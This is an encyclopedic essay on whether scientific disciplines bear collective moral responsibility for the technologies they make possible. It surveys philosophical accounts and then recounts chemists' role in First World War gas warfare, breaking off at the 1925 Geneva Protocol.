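# Collective responsibility of scientific communities for the technologies they create

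## What it means to hold a research field responsible

A research field's collective responsibility is the responsibility it bears as a group, not only through its individual members, for the technologies its work makes possible. A field here means the people who do one kind of research, together with the societies, journals, conferences and training through which they influence each other. Philosophers disagree about whether a field can bear responsibility at all. The wider question of what scientists are responsible for became prominent with the atomic bomb, according to Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, and it has returned with genetic engineering, cloning and surveillance technology. Machine learning researchers now face it too. After the Second World War, scientists and policy-makers tended to think that freedom to choose one's research conflicted with responsibility for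 its social effects. The International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021) describes a shift since then towards the view that the freedom comes with the responsibility.

In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) imagines a scientist who publishes basic research on modifying cells and describes, as a possible application, a technique for making a kind of bacterium more dangerous. Somebody then uses the article to carry out an attack. The scientist neither planned nor encouraged the attack, but did supply one of its preconditions. Ehni compares this to telling people where to find stones and mentioning that stones can break windows, which is negligent if the speaker should have known that people nearby were looking for something to throw. On this account, the scientist bears a small share of the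 responsibility.

The case could also include two referees who approved the article, an editor who accepted it, a funder who paid for the work, and a supervisor who had taught the scientist to publish everything. Judged by what they knew and did, each is at most slightly at fault. Yet the attack still happened, and nobody in the discipline habitually asked what a hostile reader might do with a result. Is there anything left to answer for once we have judged each person's own acts?

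The case is invented, but contributions are normally scattered like this. *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (Forge, 2008) says that the "single-author technology" no longer exists, even though a scientific paper can still have one author, because scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs, soldiers and politicians all have a part in what finally appears. Their contributions may also be decades apart. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* (Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe, 2015) gives the example of quantum dots, tiny crystals with unusual optical properties. Physicists found the underlying effect in 1974, and the first commercial product, a flat-panel television, came out in 2013.

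### What a field consists of

Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, divides scientific communities into levels, from all scientists, through specialties such as biology and sub-specialties such as microbiology, down to institutes, laboratories and research teams. The level matters because a team with one leader can meet and change its plans, while the world's microbiologists have no meeting where they could do the same. Most claims about what "physicists" or "biologists" should have done concern the middle levels, where organisation is hard.

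A field also includes more than its researchers. For the life sciences, the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) assigns responsibility to scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors, educators, companies, governments and several others. Some of these can make decisions. A professional society can act through its council, and often through a vote of its members. An editor can reject a paper, conference organisers can set conditions for submission, a funder can refuse money, and a university department can decide what its students must learn. But each decides only for itself. A researcher who dislikes a society's rules can usually leave it, and a paper that one journal rejects may be published in another.

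Philosophers distinguish organised groups from unorganised ones. An organised group has a procedure for making decisions as a group, as when a chemical society's council votes on a code of conduct. Strangers on a beach are an unorganised group because they have no such procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), the philosopher Peter French also looks for defined roles in an organised group, and for enforced standards of conduct that are stricter than those of society at large.

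Spruit and colleagues checked nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of a billionth of a metre, against a similar list of criteria: a way of making decisions, common aims, and tasks assigned to members. They found that the field did not meet them. They looked mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, where two of them worked and more than 100 faculty members in ten departments did nanotechnology. Berkeley had an umbrella institute, but taking part was voluntary, and researchers belonged first to chemistry, physics or materials science. One speaker who worked at the nanoscale rejected the label as useless. Nanotechnology is probably an extreme case, since older disciplines have their own departments and professional bodies, but even in those disciplines, the professional society is not the same thing as the discipline.

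### Kinds of responsibility

People who argue about scientists' responsibility often mean different things by the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated its different meanings with a story, which Johnson retells, about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety and was also responsible for the loss. The captain claimed that the winter storms were responsible, but a court disagreed.

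Causal responsibility means that one thing brought about another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breakdown. Moral responsibility means that somebody must answer for an outcome and may deserve praise or blame for it, as a drunken captain does for wrecking his ship. A driver who has a heart attack and runs through a stop sign causes the crash but is not to blame for it. Similarly, even if a weapon would not exist without a certain field's discoveries, that alone does not settle whether the field is to blame.

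Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A bank's night guard, unlike a passer-by, must check that the doors are locked. *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research* gives the usual reasons for thinking that researchers have such duties towards society: they have knowledge whose effects only they are equipped to consider, and the public often pays for their work. The paper also describes an opposing tradition, which holds that knowledge is so valuable that producing it overrides some of the duties everybody else has.

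Responsibility can concern the past or the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps to blame, for what has happened, as when an engineer skips a calculation for a bridge that then falls down. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent a harm or bring about a good, such as an engineer's duty to inspect the next bridge. The two usually go together, because we blame people for neglecting duties they had beforehand, but someone can also have a duty without being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase, and who may owe the owner something despite having done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a field might have a duty to help contain a technology even if none of its members was at fault in creating it.

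Forward-looking responsibility is the less controversial kind for groups, because it does not require the group to be at fault. One difficulty, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is deciding on what basis to assign it. The duty might fall on whoever caused the danger or on whoever is best placed to remove it. For a research field, these are often, but not always, the same people.

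Ehni uses a formula that helps make such claims explicit: X is responsible for Y to W because of Z. For instance, microbiologists (X) might be responsible to the public (W) for the spread of a dangerous method (Y) because their training lets them see the danger first (Z). The claim that physics is responsible for the bomb includes only X and Y, but most of the disagreement is about W and Z.

### The usual conditions

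When is it fair to hold anyone responsible? Fleisher and Šešelja, in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, list four conditions that philosophers commonly accept.

- Moral agency. The agent can understand moral reasons and act on them, which rules out storms and gaskets.
- Power to affect the outcome. The agent is able to prevent the harm, if not at will then reliably enough.
- Knowledge. The agent has good reason to believe that the harm is coming and that prevention might work, or is in a position to find out. Ignorance that a little effort would have cured is no defence.
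- No valid excuse. Nothing, such as coercion, excuses or justifies the failure to act.

An individual researcher meets the agency condition but often fails the power condition, because the work will go on elsewhere if one person refuses to do it. A professional society has a better claim to power and some claim to agency, though it cannot command people who never joined. A whole field may have more power than either, since a method will not get far if every competent person declines to develop it, but a field has no procedure for deciding to decline. Politi also lists intention among the conditions. Critics object most strongly to this one because they doubt that a group has a mind that can intend anything.

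The knowledge condition is also hard to apply to a large field, because a few specialists may see a danger that most of their colleagues have never thought about. The WHO warns that many life scientists may not recognise when their own work could do harm. Whether "the field knew" then depends on how many of its members need to have known, and on whether those who knew told the others.

The mismatch between agency and power also arises outside science. Fleisher and Šešelja describe three parents on a beach who see the wind sweeping twelve children out to sea. Each parent has time to swim out and save one child, but together they could save all twelve with a nearby boat that takes two adults to operate. Most people feel that the parents ought to save all the children, yet no parent can do so alone, and three people who happen to be on the same beach are not an agent. Philosophers have responded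 by giving up the agency condition, by translating the group's duty into duties of each parent, or by arguing, as Giubilini and Levy (2018) do in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, that most supposed cases of collective responsibility are really cases of individual responsibility.

### Dual use, self-governance and moratoria

Research is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In export control, the term covers goods with civilian and military uses, but its meaning in science is broader. Ehni classifies uses as intended or unintended, beneficial or harmful, and legal or criminal. Someone who sets out to build a weapon is as directly involved as any other agent, so this case raises no special problem. The hard case is a use that is harmful, criminal and unintended by the researcher. One of Ehni's examples is a published procedure for making mousepox more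 virulent, which might also work on smallpox.

Both pure and applied research can be dangerous. Forge argues that they differ in their aims and setting, not in their content. The relation between a pendulum's length and the time it takes to swing is the same for Galileo, who studied it, as for a clockmaker who uses it to build a clock.

Ehni considers four duties that a scientist who foresees misuse might have: not to do the research, to look systematically for dangerous applications, to inform the authorities, and to keep results secret. All four depend on circumstances and are a heavy burden for one person. Ehni therefore wants the scientific community, and institutions created for the purpose, to relieve the individual of as much of that burden as possible.

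A research field can take responsibility through self-governance, meaning rules that it sets and enforces on its own members without a law requiring it to. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* treats this as private institutions pursuing public policy, with precedents in industry from the end of the nineteenth century. Today, many journal editors voluntarily check submitted manuscripts for possible misuse, although, as the WHO notes, there is no international standard for weighing risk against benefit and by no means all editors make such checks. Opinions differ on how much self-governance can achieve. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* treats self-governance and research culture as central to how technologies develop, and warns that a narrow view of governance overlooks many of the available ways to influence that development.

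A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research for a limited time, unlike a ban. In 2012, leading influenza researchers called for a voluntary 60-day pause in work on mutant strains of H5N1 bird flu to allow time to debate regulation (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* defends a pause because it allows open discussion and gives governing bodies time to form. Some doubt that researchers will observe such halts. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Ehni discusses, thought research bans were too easy to break, especially across borders. The philosopher Hans Jonas largely shared that doubt but still recommended moratoria.

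### Four questions for every case

The conditions above are abstract, and historical evidence is rarely described in those terms. Fields as different as chemistry and machine learning can be compared by asking four plainer questions.

1. What did members know, and when? This is the knowledge condition with dates attached. A danger that specialists discussed before the decisive experiment left them room to act, and one that only became clear afterwards did not. Memoirs are poor evidence here, because people who have seen the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

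2. Who could act for the field? It may have been a society, a group of editors, a few eminent people whom others would follow, or nobody. The answer bears on both agency and power, and it can change within a few years as a discipline grows or moves into industry.

3. What did the field do, and at what cost to itself? A resolution costs an afternoon, while stopping experiments may cost grants, careers and the credit for a discovery. A field that pays such a price gives better evidence of taking the danger seriously than one that issues a statement. Cost can also excuse. Spruit and colleagues, following the philosopher Stephanie Collins, hold that researchers must organise themselves only where they can do it without considerable personal and moral cost.

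4. What changed as a result? Work may have stopped, a law may have passed, or everything may have gone on as before. "As a result" is the difficult part, since governments, companies and armies were usually acting at the same time for reasons of their own. A field may also do everything anyone could ask of it and fail, or do nothing and be lucky.

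## Can a scientific discipline bear moral responsibility?

The argument that it cannot is short.

1. Only a moral agent can bear responsibility, and an agent must be able to understand reasons and act on them.
2. A group can do that only if it has a procedure for reaching decisions as a group.
3. A discipline has no such procedure.
4. So a discipline bears no responsibility. Whatever people blame "chemistry" for is the responsibility of particular chemists, or of organised groups such as chemical societies.

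Politi reports that some philosophers go further and think that no group of any kind can be responsible. Under the argument above, a discipline cannot be responsible, but an oil company can be responsible for a spill because its board can weigh reasons and change course.

The premise about procedures is the easiest to question, because philosophers disagree about what makes a group a single agent. Politi describes two looser standards. Margaret Gilbert requires only that all the members share an aim, know that they share it, and act accordingly. Michael Bratman objects that people could meet this standard without communicating, and requires them to cooperate in a shared activity. A discipline would have trouble meeting either standard. Two virologists may both want to know how a virus spreads, but they may be racing each other to publish, and neither has made any commitment about how others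 will use the answer.

Some philosophers of science already treat scientific communities as agents of a kind. Alexander Bird, for example, holds that a community can possess knowledge and can have aims that differ from those of its members. But a community may know something without being able to act on it. Suppose one paper contains half of a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, and another contains the other half. The field may in some sense know the method, but if nobody has read both papers, nobody is in a position to decide anything about it.

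The argument seems to hold for most disciplines today. Whether its conclusion matters depends on how much responsibility individual scientists and scientific societies have. Excusing the discipline makes little difference if they are responsible for everything that goes wrong, but if scientists have no duty to consider the social effects of their work, there may be nobody in science to hold responsible.

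### Are scientists exempt?

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1947 that limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter are unthinkable, because understanding nature takes everything people are capable of and so "man can dare to accept no handicaps". Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, takes Bridgman to mean that knowledge is so valuable to society that scientists should be free both to choose their research and to ignore what it might do outside science. Politicians, ethicists or the public would consider those effects instead.

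Douglas replies that taking on a role rarely cancels the duties everybody has. New parents acquire duties towards their child and keep all their others. One exception is the defence lawyer, who need not report a client's past crime, although other people should. But this exemption works only because the justice system gives somebody else the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the equivalent job in science, and it would be hard to create. Researchers make choices with social consequences during a project, for instance when they adjust a method or decide how to characterise their data. An outsider who took over their responsibility would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to overrule them. Scientists would then lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect.

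Douglas also denies that knowledge is more important than everything else. If it were, parents would willingly let researchers test chemicals on their children, since controlled experiments on people are the best way to learn how a chemical affects them.

Scientists still have the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent. Someone who burns off the brush in a dry field is reckless if they know the fire may spread and don't care, and negligent if it never occurs to them to think about how to control it. With negligence, it is hard to decide how much foresight to expect. Douglas thinks this is easier to judge in the case of scientists than of most people, because scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work, so one can look at what a researcher's colleagues were saying at the time.

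This seems a good answer to Bridgman, but it assigns duties only to individuals. Politi quotes a later essay in which Douglas says that freedom and responsibility "must rest with the individual scientist". A chemist who drops a project because she foresees that the compound would make an effective poison has been neither reckless nor negligent, but another laboratory may still make the compound a year later.

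According to Politi, Janet Kourany thinks that the scientific community has the power that the single chemist lacks. Kourany compares scientists to workers, who cannot change the conditions in a factory alone but can through a union. Similarly, a scientific community that collectively refused to pursue some kind of research could effectively control what happens. Politi objects that a union can do this because it is organised, with a few people who represent the rest. A union also has a list of members, can hold a ballot, and can keep track of who is on strike. Kourany's comparison works only if a discipline has something similar.

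Still, workers who had no way of deciding anything together once formed unions. A discipline may now lack a procedure for making collective decisions, but its members might be able to create one. Do they have a duty to do so?

### A duty to organise

Fleisher and Šešelja think scientific disciplines sometimes bear moral responsibility. They build on Hindriks's *The Duty to Join Forces* (2019), which argues that when no individual can prevent a harm, each person may have a duty to approach others, convince them to help, and then act with them.

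The three parents on the beach can save only three of the twelve children by swimming, but all of them if two parents take the boat. According to Fleisher and Šešelja, each parent's duty at this point is to mobilise the others by telling them about the boat, saying they are willing to use it, and listening if another parent speaks first. Once two parents have agreed on the plan, they form what Fleisher and Šešelja call a mobilised group. Because the pair can now save all the children, it has a duty to do so. Nobody had that duty before the two agreed, because nobody could have carried it out.

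On this account, who is to blame therefore depends on how the parents fail. If nobody mentions the boat, each parent is to blame for keeping quiet, but the three have not failed in a duty to save everyone, because they never acquired it. If two of them agree to take the boat and then argue about who should steer until it is too late, the pair is to blame as a group.

Fleisher and Šešelja answer the argument against by relaxing its premise that only agents can be responsible. They accept that a mobilised group is usually not a full moral agent, because two people who have made one plan do not have a standing procedure for making decisions. Following Hindriks, they say that the premise was meant to exclude animals, small children and others who cannot respond to moral reasons, and that it gives us no ground for excluding a group made up entirely of competent adults. Stephanie Collins had earlier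 proposed a duty to turn the group into a proper agent, which would leave the premise unchanged. Fleisher and Šešelja find this excessive, since the parents need to agree on a plan quickly and have no use for long-term procedures.

A sceptic can accept most of this, because the duty to mobilise belongs to individuals, and sceptics don't deny that individuals have duties. *Being Jointly Obligated* (2023) goes further, giving a reductive account of duties to act jointly and opposing attempts to treat them as duties of the group. In the case of the quarrelling parents, blaming each parent for quarrelling seems to leave nothing out.

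A larger group's failure may be harder to divide among its members. Fleisher and Šešelja give an example from medicine. In the early twentieth century, researchers considered two causes of stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria, and dropped the bacterial hypothesis without having disproved it. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause. Fleisher and Šešelja imagine that the researchers had agreed in time to rescue the hypothesis with a new grant scheme, but then deliberated over the scheme for so long that the research ended anyway. Perhaps every participant raised reasonable points and answered letters promptly, but the community would still have failed at a task it had taken on.

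Fleisher and Šešelja wrote about harms to knowledge, such as the loss of a good hypothesis. Hindriks's original duty concerns moral harms, so it should also apply to dangerous technologies. The size of a scientific discipline is a more serious difficulty.

### When thousands must act

The parents can all see the children, the boat and each other. The boat needs a crew of two, so a parent who speaks up needs only one other person to agree. By contrast, fifty specialists in a field of 20,000 researchers might realise that a new method would make a certain weapon easy to build. Widespread refusal to work on the method could hold it back, but one specialist's refusal would not, and a letter from that specialist would not persuade thousands of others to refuse.

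Researchers in a large field may think it pointless to refuse the work, and they may also think it pointless to persuade their colleagues. Both beliefs raise the problem of insignificant hands, which Hindriks (2021) defines as the challenge of explaining why anyone must contribute to an important outcome when one contribution alone does no good. Politi notes that Fleisher and Šešelja do not address this problem. If everybody thinks persuasion is pointless, no mobilised group forms, and the duty to prevent the harm never arises.

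Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that nobody has to contribute. For example, he considers it permissible to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon, because no single driver emits enough to cause harm. He thinks drivers should instead lobby their government to ban such trips. But as Hindriks replies, no single citizen controls the government either, so the same reasoning would excuse everyone from lobbying.

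Shelly Kagan comes to nearly the opposite conclusion by calculating expected effects. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sold. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. The same could be true of a petition asking a scientific society to call for a halt. If the society's council would be unmoved by zero signatures but persuaded by 20,000, then some number in between makes the difference, even if nobody can find out which. On this view, almost everybody should contribute, as long as the expected benefit outweighs the burden of contributing.

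Hindriks objects that the result depends too much on what people happen to know. If the butcher numbers the chickens, customers may buy any of them except number 25. Similarly, if a petition's public counter shows twelve names an hour before the deadline, the thirteenth person has almost no reason to sign by Kagan's calculation.

Hindriks's own solution uses thresholds. Let p be the probability that the good outcome comes about, and let Δp be the amount by which one person's contribution raises it. That person ought to contribute, unless a weightier duty conflicts, exactly if

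- Δp is large enough,
- p is high enough, and
- the person has adequate reason to believe both of these things.

How much is "enough" depends on what is at stake and how burdensome the contribution is. Hindriks compares people searching a shopping centre for a lost teddy bear with people searching for a lost child. After an hour without success, they may stop looking for the bear but not for the child, even though the chance of success is the same.

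The thresholds also explain why someone may have to persuade others without yet having to do anything else. In another of Hindriks's examples, a dehydrated hiker will survive only if three others all give up their remaining water. If one of them refuses and cannot be persuaded, the other two may keep their water, since giving it up would save nobody. If the one who refuses might be persuaded, the other two have to try. Similarly, a scientist may be free to continue with a dangerous project when the leading laboratories are certain to continue with theirs, but must try to persuade them to stop if there is a decent chance that they would.

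Politi contrasts a postdoc who has to publish an article by the end of the month with a world-famous professor, and concludes that on Hindriks's account the duty to do the talking falls on people with knowledge and power, while the rest are excused. I don't expect the thresholds to excuse junior researchers so generally.

 

The higher the stakes, the less influence a scientist needs to have a duty to act. If signing a letter takes ten minutes and slightly raises the chance of preventing a massacre, even a postdoc probably has a duty to sign it. A better excuse than lack of influence would be that signing would harm the postdoc, for instance by angering the supervisor on whom their next job depends.

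A duty that exists only once people have mobilised is also odd, because a field whose members never discuss the danger cannot fail, as a field, to prevent it. In another paper, Hindriks criticises theories on which people must act only once enough others are ready to, because such theories do not do justice to the urgency of the harm. Fleisher and Šešelja partly avoid this criticism, since they hold that everyone in a position to know of the danger must speak up whatever the others do. But their account still treats a field's silence as thousands of individual failures rather than a collective one.

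### Special roles

If a thousand hikers meet the dehydrated one, they face a different problem. Hindriks supposes that seven bottles would make survival secure. With no time to talk and nothing to tell the hikers apart, all of them have to hand over their water. But if they wear numbered shirts, one person with a 1, two with a 2, and so on, then the seven people with a 7 are the obvious donors, and the other 993 can keep their bottles. In a discipline, an office such as the presidency of a society could serve the same purpose as the numbers.

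Rolin (2017), in *Scientific Community*, develops a theory of such roles, using an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Everyone on a beach has a general duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but if they all rush into the water, more people may drown, so it is better to give the job to a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is everyone's general duty, assigned to one person.

Rolin applies this to the duty to give reasons for one's claims and respond to criticism. Some archaeologists, for instance, have used orally transmitted stories about floods as evidence of real floods. Folklorists know that similar stories occur almost everywhere, so the stories are poor evidence about any particular place. A folklorist gains little from attending archaeology conferences to explain this, and it would be absurd to require all folklorists to go. Rolin argues that some of them still have a moral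 duty to intervene. Someone who notices that a neighbouring field is about to publish something dangerous may be in a similar position, with specialist knowledge and no professional reward for using it.

Politi objects that Rolin does not explain how anybody gets a special role. Lifeguards have training and a recognised position, so everyone on the beach knows whose job it is to carry out a rescue. A scientist who has become popular through blogs and television also has a special relation to the public, but may use it to push a personal agenda. Politi also objects that Rolin asks too much of a few people and too little of everybody else.

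Rolin at least partly answers the complaint about everybody else. The other people on the beach keep a secondary responsibility and must take over if the lifeguard is not up to the task. But bathers can see both the swimmer and the lifeguard, so the example does not address how people would find out that they need to take over. Most members of a large discipline could not say which committee is supposed to watch for dangerous applications, or whether it has met this year.

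### Checking on each other

Politi's own proposal adds a duty to check. It draws on another of Collins's examples, in which five strangers are sunbathing near a drowning swimmer they can reach only by motorboat. Two people have to drag the boat to the water and hold it while a third starts it, and two more must already be on board to pull the swimmer in. Only one of the five, Laura, knows anything about rescues. She gives everyone a task, the others do as she says, and the swimmer lives.

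Collins holds that a group can bear duties if its members commit to abide by its decisions, if it makes those decisions by a procedure that takes in members' views without simply adding them up, and if carrying out the decisions requires members to do things that count as the group's actions. Members without a special task still have what Collins calls membership duties. These may only require them to check that whoever is supposed to do something is doing it, and to take further action if not.

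Politi applies this to research teams. A team might give one person the job of thinking about misuse, while the others continue the experiments and check that the job is getting done. But according to research that Politi cites, laboratories often recruit an ethicist or another scholar from the humanities or social sciences to handle "the ethics part" and do nothing more. Politi suggests that each team write its own policy, which would work like a constitution and protect junior members who have little power to question their seniors.

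This is a sensible plan for twelve people in one building. Politi thinks it might scale up to a whole discipline, but admits that a worldwide specialty could hardly choose its representatives directly. Politi suggests starting with a shared constitution that sets out members' duties. The field could then treat researchers who ignore the constitution as no longer belonging to the community or speaking for it.

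It is unclear what disowning a researcher would achieve, since that person could still do the experiment and the result would be just as dangerous. Disowning people could even become an excuse if, after a disaster, a discipline claimed that somebody it had trained and funded for twenty years had never really been a member. The problem of insignificant hands also applies to checking for misuse. In a team of twelve, people notice when nobody asks about misuse, but among 20,000 researchers, everybody can assume that somebody else has asked.

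The proposal is more promising where scientists already check each other's work. Referees read manuscripts, panels read grant applications, and departments examine doctoral theses. Each can also ask about misuse and refuse to proceed until it has an answer. Collins's conditions can therefore apply to much of a discipline's work, but they apply to journals, funders and universities separately, and the discipline as a whole still makes no decisions.

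### "Everybody did it"

All the replies so far compare what people did with what they ought to have done. Lefevere and Schliesser (2015), in *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices*, argue that a scientific community can also be at fault for its standards of what people ought to do, even when every member has followed them. They call the resulting excuse "The-Everybody-Did-It" syndrome and regard it as a symptom of collective negligence.

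Their main example is the 2008 financial crisis. The Dutch government's economic forecasting agency later studied why it had failed to consider how the collapse of a bank like Lehman Brothers could affect the economy. In its report, the agency repeatedly pointed out that all other forecasting agencies had failed in the same way. This defence has some force, since the Dutch forecasters did what competent forecasters did everywhere, but such a widespread failure is also a reason to worry about forecasting as a discipline.

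Lefevere and Schliesser criticise Douglas's standard, which measures a scientist's foresight by what colleagues were discussing. They doubt that scientists communicate as well as this standard requires. Financial firms keep their trading strategies secret, and engineers and medical researchers often patent a technique before they publish it. Lefevere and Schliesser also think the standard is circular, because a scientific community supplies the standard by which others judge its own members. If its journals reject a warning and nobody discusses it at conferences, the warning does not become part of what a reasonable member should have known, even if it was correct. By contrast, an English court in 1837 asked what a prudent person would have done when it judged a man whose badly built haystack had caught fire and destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He had ignored several warnings over five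 weeks.

Lefevere and Schliesser hold that a scientific community can be blameworthy for consequences that none of its members foresaw, if it failed to foresee them because it had become closed to other approaches. To prevent this, they propose keeping competing approaches alive in the field. In their view, ordinary researchers can keep working within one approach if they are reasonably open-minded, but those who advise governments or otherwise bring research into policy have a duty to seek out rival views. They also suggest that governments could reserve 10 to 25 per cent of their research budgets for purposes such as replicating results, criticising dominant research programmes and studying social consequences.

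They write mostly about economics and other sciences that advise governments, but a laboratory science could have the same fault. Without anyone breaking a rule, its students might learn to handle dangerous materials safely but never hear about deliberate misuse, and its referees might regard a paragraph on misuse as padding.

A sceptic could reply that a community, like a badly designed bridge, can be faulty without being blameworthy. Blame requires that somebody could have corrected the standards and failed to, and the people in that position are editors, advisers and officers of societies. This is a fair point, and Lefevere and Schliesser's own list of duties supports it, since it is addressed to such people. However, it would be hard to see what they had done wrong by looking only at their individual conduct, because each of them could show that it was normal, so one has to evaluate the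 community's standards first.

### A field whose societies stayed silent

Suppose the fifty specialists in the field of 20,000 say nothing in public, the field's two professional societies never mention the danger, and somebody builds the weapon and uses it.

By the argument that opened this section, the societies may be to blame, because they are organised groups and could have spoken out. Each of the fifty specialists may also be to blame, but there is no separate question of whether the field is. Bridgman would not blame any of them as scientists, because he thought it was up to others to control how their knowledge was used. Douglas would call the specialists who continued to develop the method reckless, and would call colleagues negligent if they should have seen the danger but did not, even though the societies had also stayed silent.

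Kourany's comparison suggests a harsher judgement of the field, because it had the power to stop the work and never used it. Fleisher and Šešelja would answer that the field did not yet have that power. They would blame the fifty for not trying to mobilise anyone, and any colleagues who refused to listen. Hindriks's judgement would depend first on the chance of success. If one letter from a respected specialist would have persuaded a society's council, there is little excuse for not writing it. If the council was certain to ignore any letter and nobody else would have listened, the specialists may have had no duty to write.

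On Rolin's view, the societies' officers were primarily responsible if their role was to watch for such dangers, and once they failed, responsibility passed to the members. On Politi's account, members who never asked what their council was doing are also at fault, but the account is less informative about researchers who belonged to neither society.

Most of these verdicts depend on the fifty specialists having seen the danger. Suppose nobody in the field saw it, because no journal published on misuse and no course covered it. Nobody would be negligent by Douglas's standard, since there was no discussion to follow, and Fleisher and Šešelja could blame only people who had been in a position to find out. Lefevere and Schliesser could still blame the field, for instance if arms-control experts had been describing this kind of weapon for years in journals that the field's members did not read.

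## Chemists and chemical weapons, 1915 to today

During the First World War, the chemical industries of seven countries produced some 48 different poisons for their armies. In 1926 the American Chemical Society lobbied every US senator against a treaty that banned poison gas. The society had officers, a council and meetings that passed resolutions, so nobody can excuse it by saying that its members had no way to act together.

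### Gas warfare, 1914 to 1918

In September 1914 the German army set up a committee to look for chemicals it could use in battle. Its members included the physical chemist Walther Nernst and Carl Duisberg, who ran Bayer. The committee first produced irritants, which had little effect. Fritz Haber, who joined later, proposed chlorine, which can kill and sinks into trenches because it is heavier than air. Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin and was well known for a method of making ammonia, the starting material for fertiliser and explosives.

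The Germans called off seven attempts at a gas attack near Ypres, in Belgium, because the wind was unfavourable. When it turned on 22 April 1915, they opened more than 5,000 cylinders and released about 150 tonnes of chlorine, which drifted over the French and British lines. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000, though Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, puts the deaths only in the hundreds.

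Haber then turned the institute over to gas research. It grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to almost 2,000 in 1918, about 150 of them scientists. One department looked for new poisons, another tested them on animals, and others developed gas masks or checked the quality of what industry delivered. The staff seem to have accepted the change without much resistance. Schummer estimates that about 1,000 German scientists eventually worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. The historian Florian Schmaltz told Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015) that Haber was not the first to suggest gas, and that its use would have been unthinkable without many other chemists who advised the war ministry.

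The Allies soon had their own programmes. British politicians debated whether to retaliate in kind, but by September 1915 British troops were releasing chlorine too. In March 1916 Britain opened a testing site at Porton Down. France centralised its research in laboratories near Paris. In the United States, the American Chemical Society had been campaigning since 1915 to enlist chemists in the war effort. Within two months of the country entering the war in April 1917, the Bureau of Mines had recruited 118 chemists from companies, government agencies and 21 university laboratories. By the armistice, the US Army's Edgewood Arsenal was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day.

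Estimates of the casualties differ widely. In 1937 Augustin Prentiss, an officer in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, estimated about 90,000 dead and 1.3 million injured. Schummer gives 300,000 dead and about a million injured but warns against relying on these figures. Many shells contained both explosive and poison, so doctors could not always tell which had killed a soldier. Phosgene, the deadliest of the gases, can take days to kill. Records from the Eastern Front are also poor.

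### Staudinger's warning and Haber's answer

Few chemists objected. One who did was Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, who had a doctorate in chemistry. According to TU Freiberg's exhibition text *A Woman Says No*, she called poison gas a perversion of science and asked Haber to give it up. She shot herself soon after Ypres, as Haber was preparing to leave for the Eastern Front, but her reasons are uncertain.

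The best-known dissenter was Hermann Staudinger, a German professor of chemistry in Zurich who later won a Nobel Prize for work on polymers. *La technique moderne et la guerre*, which he published in the journal of the Red Cross in 1919, argued that energy from coal had made nations rich but had also removed the natural limits on destruction. German coal supplied about seven times as much power per inhabitant in 1912 as in 1871. Armies in Napoleon's time had about a hundredth of the saltpetre available for explosives in 1919. Poisons had once been rare, but a factory could now make phosgene from carbon monoxide and chlorine more cheaply than many dyes. Even a weak country could produce such weapons in quantity, so no country could protect itself by arming. Staudinger concluded that scientific technology brings great responsibilities, and he asked the Red Cross, which had appealed against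 gas in 1918, to warn the world again.

In a memorandum to Haber, Staudinger wrote that "we chemists" would have a duty to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology. On this view, the duty falls on chemists as a profession, including those who did not work on gas, because they understand what industry can now produce. According to TU Freiberg, Haber answered that Staudinger had stabbed Germany in the back at the time of its greatest need. This accusation did not address Staudinger's argument about technology. Haber thought that a scientist serves humanity in peacetime and the fatherland in war.

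Schummer rejects this defence, arguing that morality is impartial and that a "moral duty to my nation" is therefore a contradiction in terms. That seems too quick, because most people think they owe more to their own family than to strangers and don't regard this as a moral failure. Schummer's argument about arms races is better. If patriotism entitled German chemists to develop new poisons, it entitled French, British and American chemists to do the same, and within months of Ypres German soldiers were facing gas as well.

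Staudinger later qualified his opposition to gas. In *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique*, his second piece for the Red Cross, written around 1925, he reported that casualty statistics had changed expert opinion, and argued that a special ban on gas was no longer justifiable because modern explosives were just as dangerous. He wanted a convention to protect people behind the front from every kind of attack, above all poison. In a footnote, he complained that the French translator of the 1919 article had turned *unheilvoll*, roughly "disastrous", into "criminal". His main fear had been of industrial war in general, which a treaty about one weapon did little to address.

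### Why American chemists opposed the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but it left countries free to make and store them. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) credits the Protocol with making these weapons illegitimate, which prepared the way for later treaties that abolished them. The United States had helped to draft the Protocol, and ratification looked easy. In 1922 the Senate had approved a similar ban by 72 votes to none, though that treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

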